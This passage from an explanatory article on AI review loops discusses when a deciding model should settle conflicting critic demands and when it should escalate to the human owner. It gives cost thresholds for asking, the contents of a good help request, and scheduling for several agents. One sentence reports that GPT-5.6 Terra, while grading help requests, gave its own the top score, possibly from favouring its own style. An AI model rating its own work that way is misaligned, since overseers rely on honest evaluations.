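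No such arithmetic is available for code, so the builder has to run the loop without one of the critics and see whether it succeeds. If it does, the other critics are compatible, because the finished draft satisfies them all. If it fails, they may still be compatible, because the generator may have missed a solution. The person who receives the final set should therefore know that it lists demands this generator couldn't meet together.

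Six of these tests, at up to five rounds each and $20 a round, could cost $600, while asking an engineer straight away costs $100. The log can reduce the number of tests needed. In the shop's cycle, only the security critic and the test suite ever object, so no search is needed. Each successful test also leaves a finished draft that satisfies every critic still in the test, and a person can choose between finished drafts more easily than between abstract rules.

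### A deciding model or the owner

A deciding model is well suited to questions of fact, such as whether a finding is real or whether two requests call for the same code. If the critics' requests are compatible, it may also find the repair that the generator missed.

A model is a poor choice for deciding which demand to give up. It could easily conclude that a leaflet should be 230 words long, without knowing that the printed sheet has room for only 200. The person who owns the requirements knows why each one exists and has the authority to change it. The owner can delegate some of these decisions by writing down in advance which limits may change and by how much, for example that the benefits part may shrink to 50 words but the dosage part may not shrink. *Relic* (2026) suggests a similar division for organisations made up of AI agents, in which the agents can handle routine, reversible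 matters, while decisions that are high-impact, irreversible or still unresolved may need a person.

The choice also depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose asking a person costs *h*, a wrong decision costs *c*, and the model is right with probability *p*. Letting the model decide costs (1 − *p*)*c* on average, so it is better to ask when

*p* < 1 − *h*/*c*.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives how sure a model should be before it decides without asking an engineer. If asking costs $100 and a mistake costs $500, the model should be at least 80% sure. If a mistake costs $2,000, it should be at least 95% sure. Even the unanimous verdicts of Kohli's nine models fell short of 95%.

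The rule assumes that the model judges its own chances accurately and that the person is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops the second assumption. If the person is right with probability *q*, and the cost of letting the model finish is negligible, the threshold becomes *q* − *h*/*c*. With *q* at 97% and a $2,000 mistake, the threshold falls from 95% to 92%. An engineer who doesn't know why the length limit exists is less likely to be right than the leaflet's owner, so asking is less worthwhile if the case goes to whoever is free.

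### What the person needs to know

Chen and colleagues list four things that a request for help should contain: what is blocking the work, what the agent has done so far, what it needs, and how to tell when work can resume. For the leaflet, the request could read:

> The demands on benefits, risks and dosage need 230 words, but the limit is 200, so no leaflet can meet them all. The balance rule adds a second conflict. The attached draft has 230 words and meets every other demand. Could you raise the limit to 230, or lower the minimum for benefits to 50 or for dosage to 20? The loop can restart after any one of these changes.

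In the experiment, the agents nearly always named the obstacle and the help they wanted, but 35.7% of their requests left out part of what they had already done or checked. Kimi K2.5 asked for help in 82% of the runs that needed it, but only 52.7% of its requests contained enough information for someone to act on. GPT-5.6 Terra rated all the requests and gave its own the highest rating (92.1%). It rated them without seeing which model had written each one, but it may still have favoured its own style.

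A request from a review loop should also list the rounds in which each finding appeared and the trigger that fired. Without these details, the person can't tell a real conflict from a false alarm, and may relax a sound requirement to satisfy a mistaken critic.

### Several loops and one person

One person often looks after several loops, so each question delays the answers to the others. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model this situation mathematically in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*. Each agent is missing one piece of information. In each period, the agent can search for that information, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on it. The person is only sometimes available and answers at most one question per period. The model assigns a penalty to delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

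Searching before asking can spare the person a question. A project's documents might explain that the 40-line limit on functions doesn't apply to security code. But each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If the documents have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and each search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of succeeding. The next search's chance falls to 17% after one failure, 10% after two, and 6% after three.

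An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking sooner, because the person may answer while it works. In a review loop, this means asking about conflicting demands right away while the generator addresses unrelated findings. The generator should not change code that depends on the answer. If it finds the answer before the person replies, it can withdraw the question.

Wang and colleagues also prove that no policy that considers each task separately is always best for the whole group, because the value of answering one question depends on which others are waiting. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In simulations with three or four tasks, it cost 18% to 31% less on average than three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the chance of finding information by searching is known, so real savings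 would probably be smaller.
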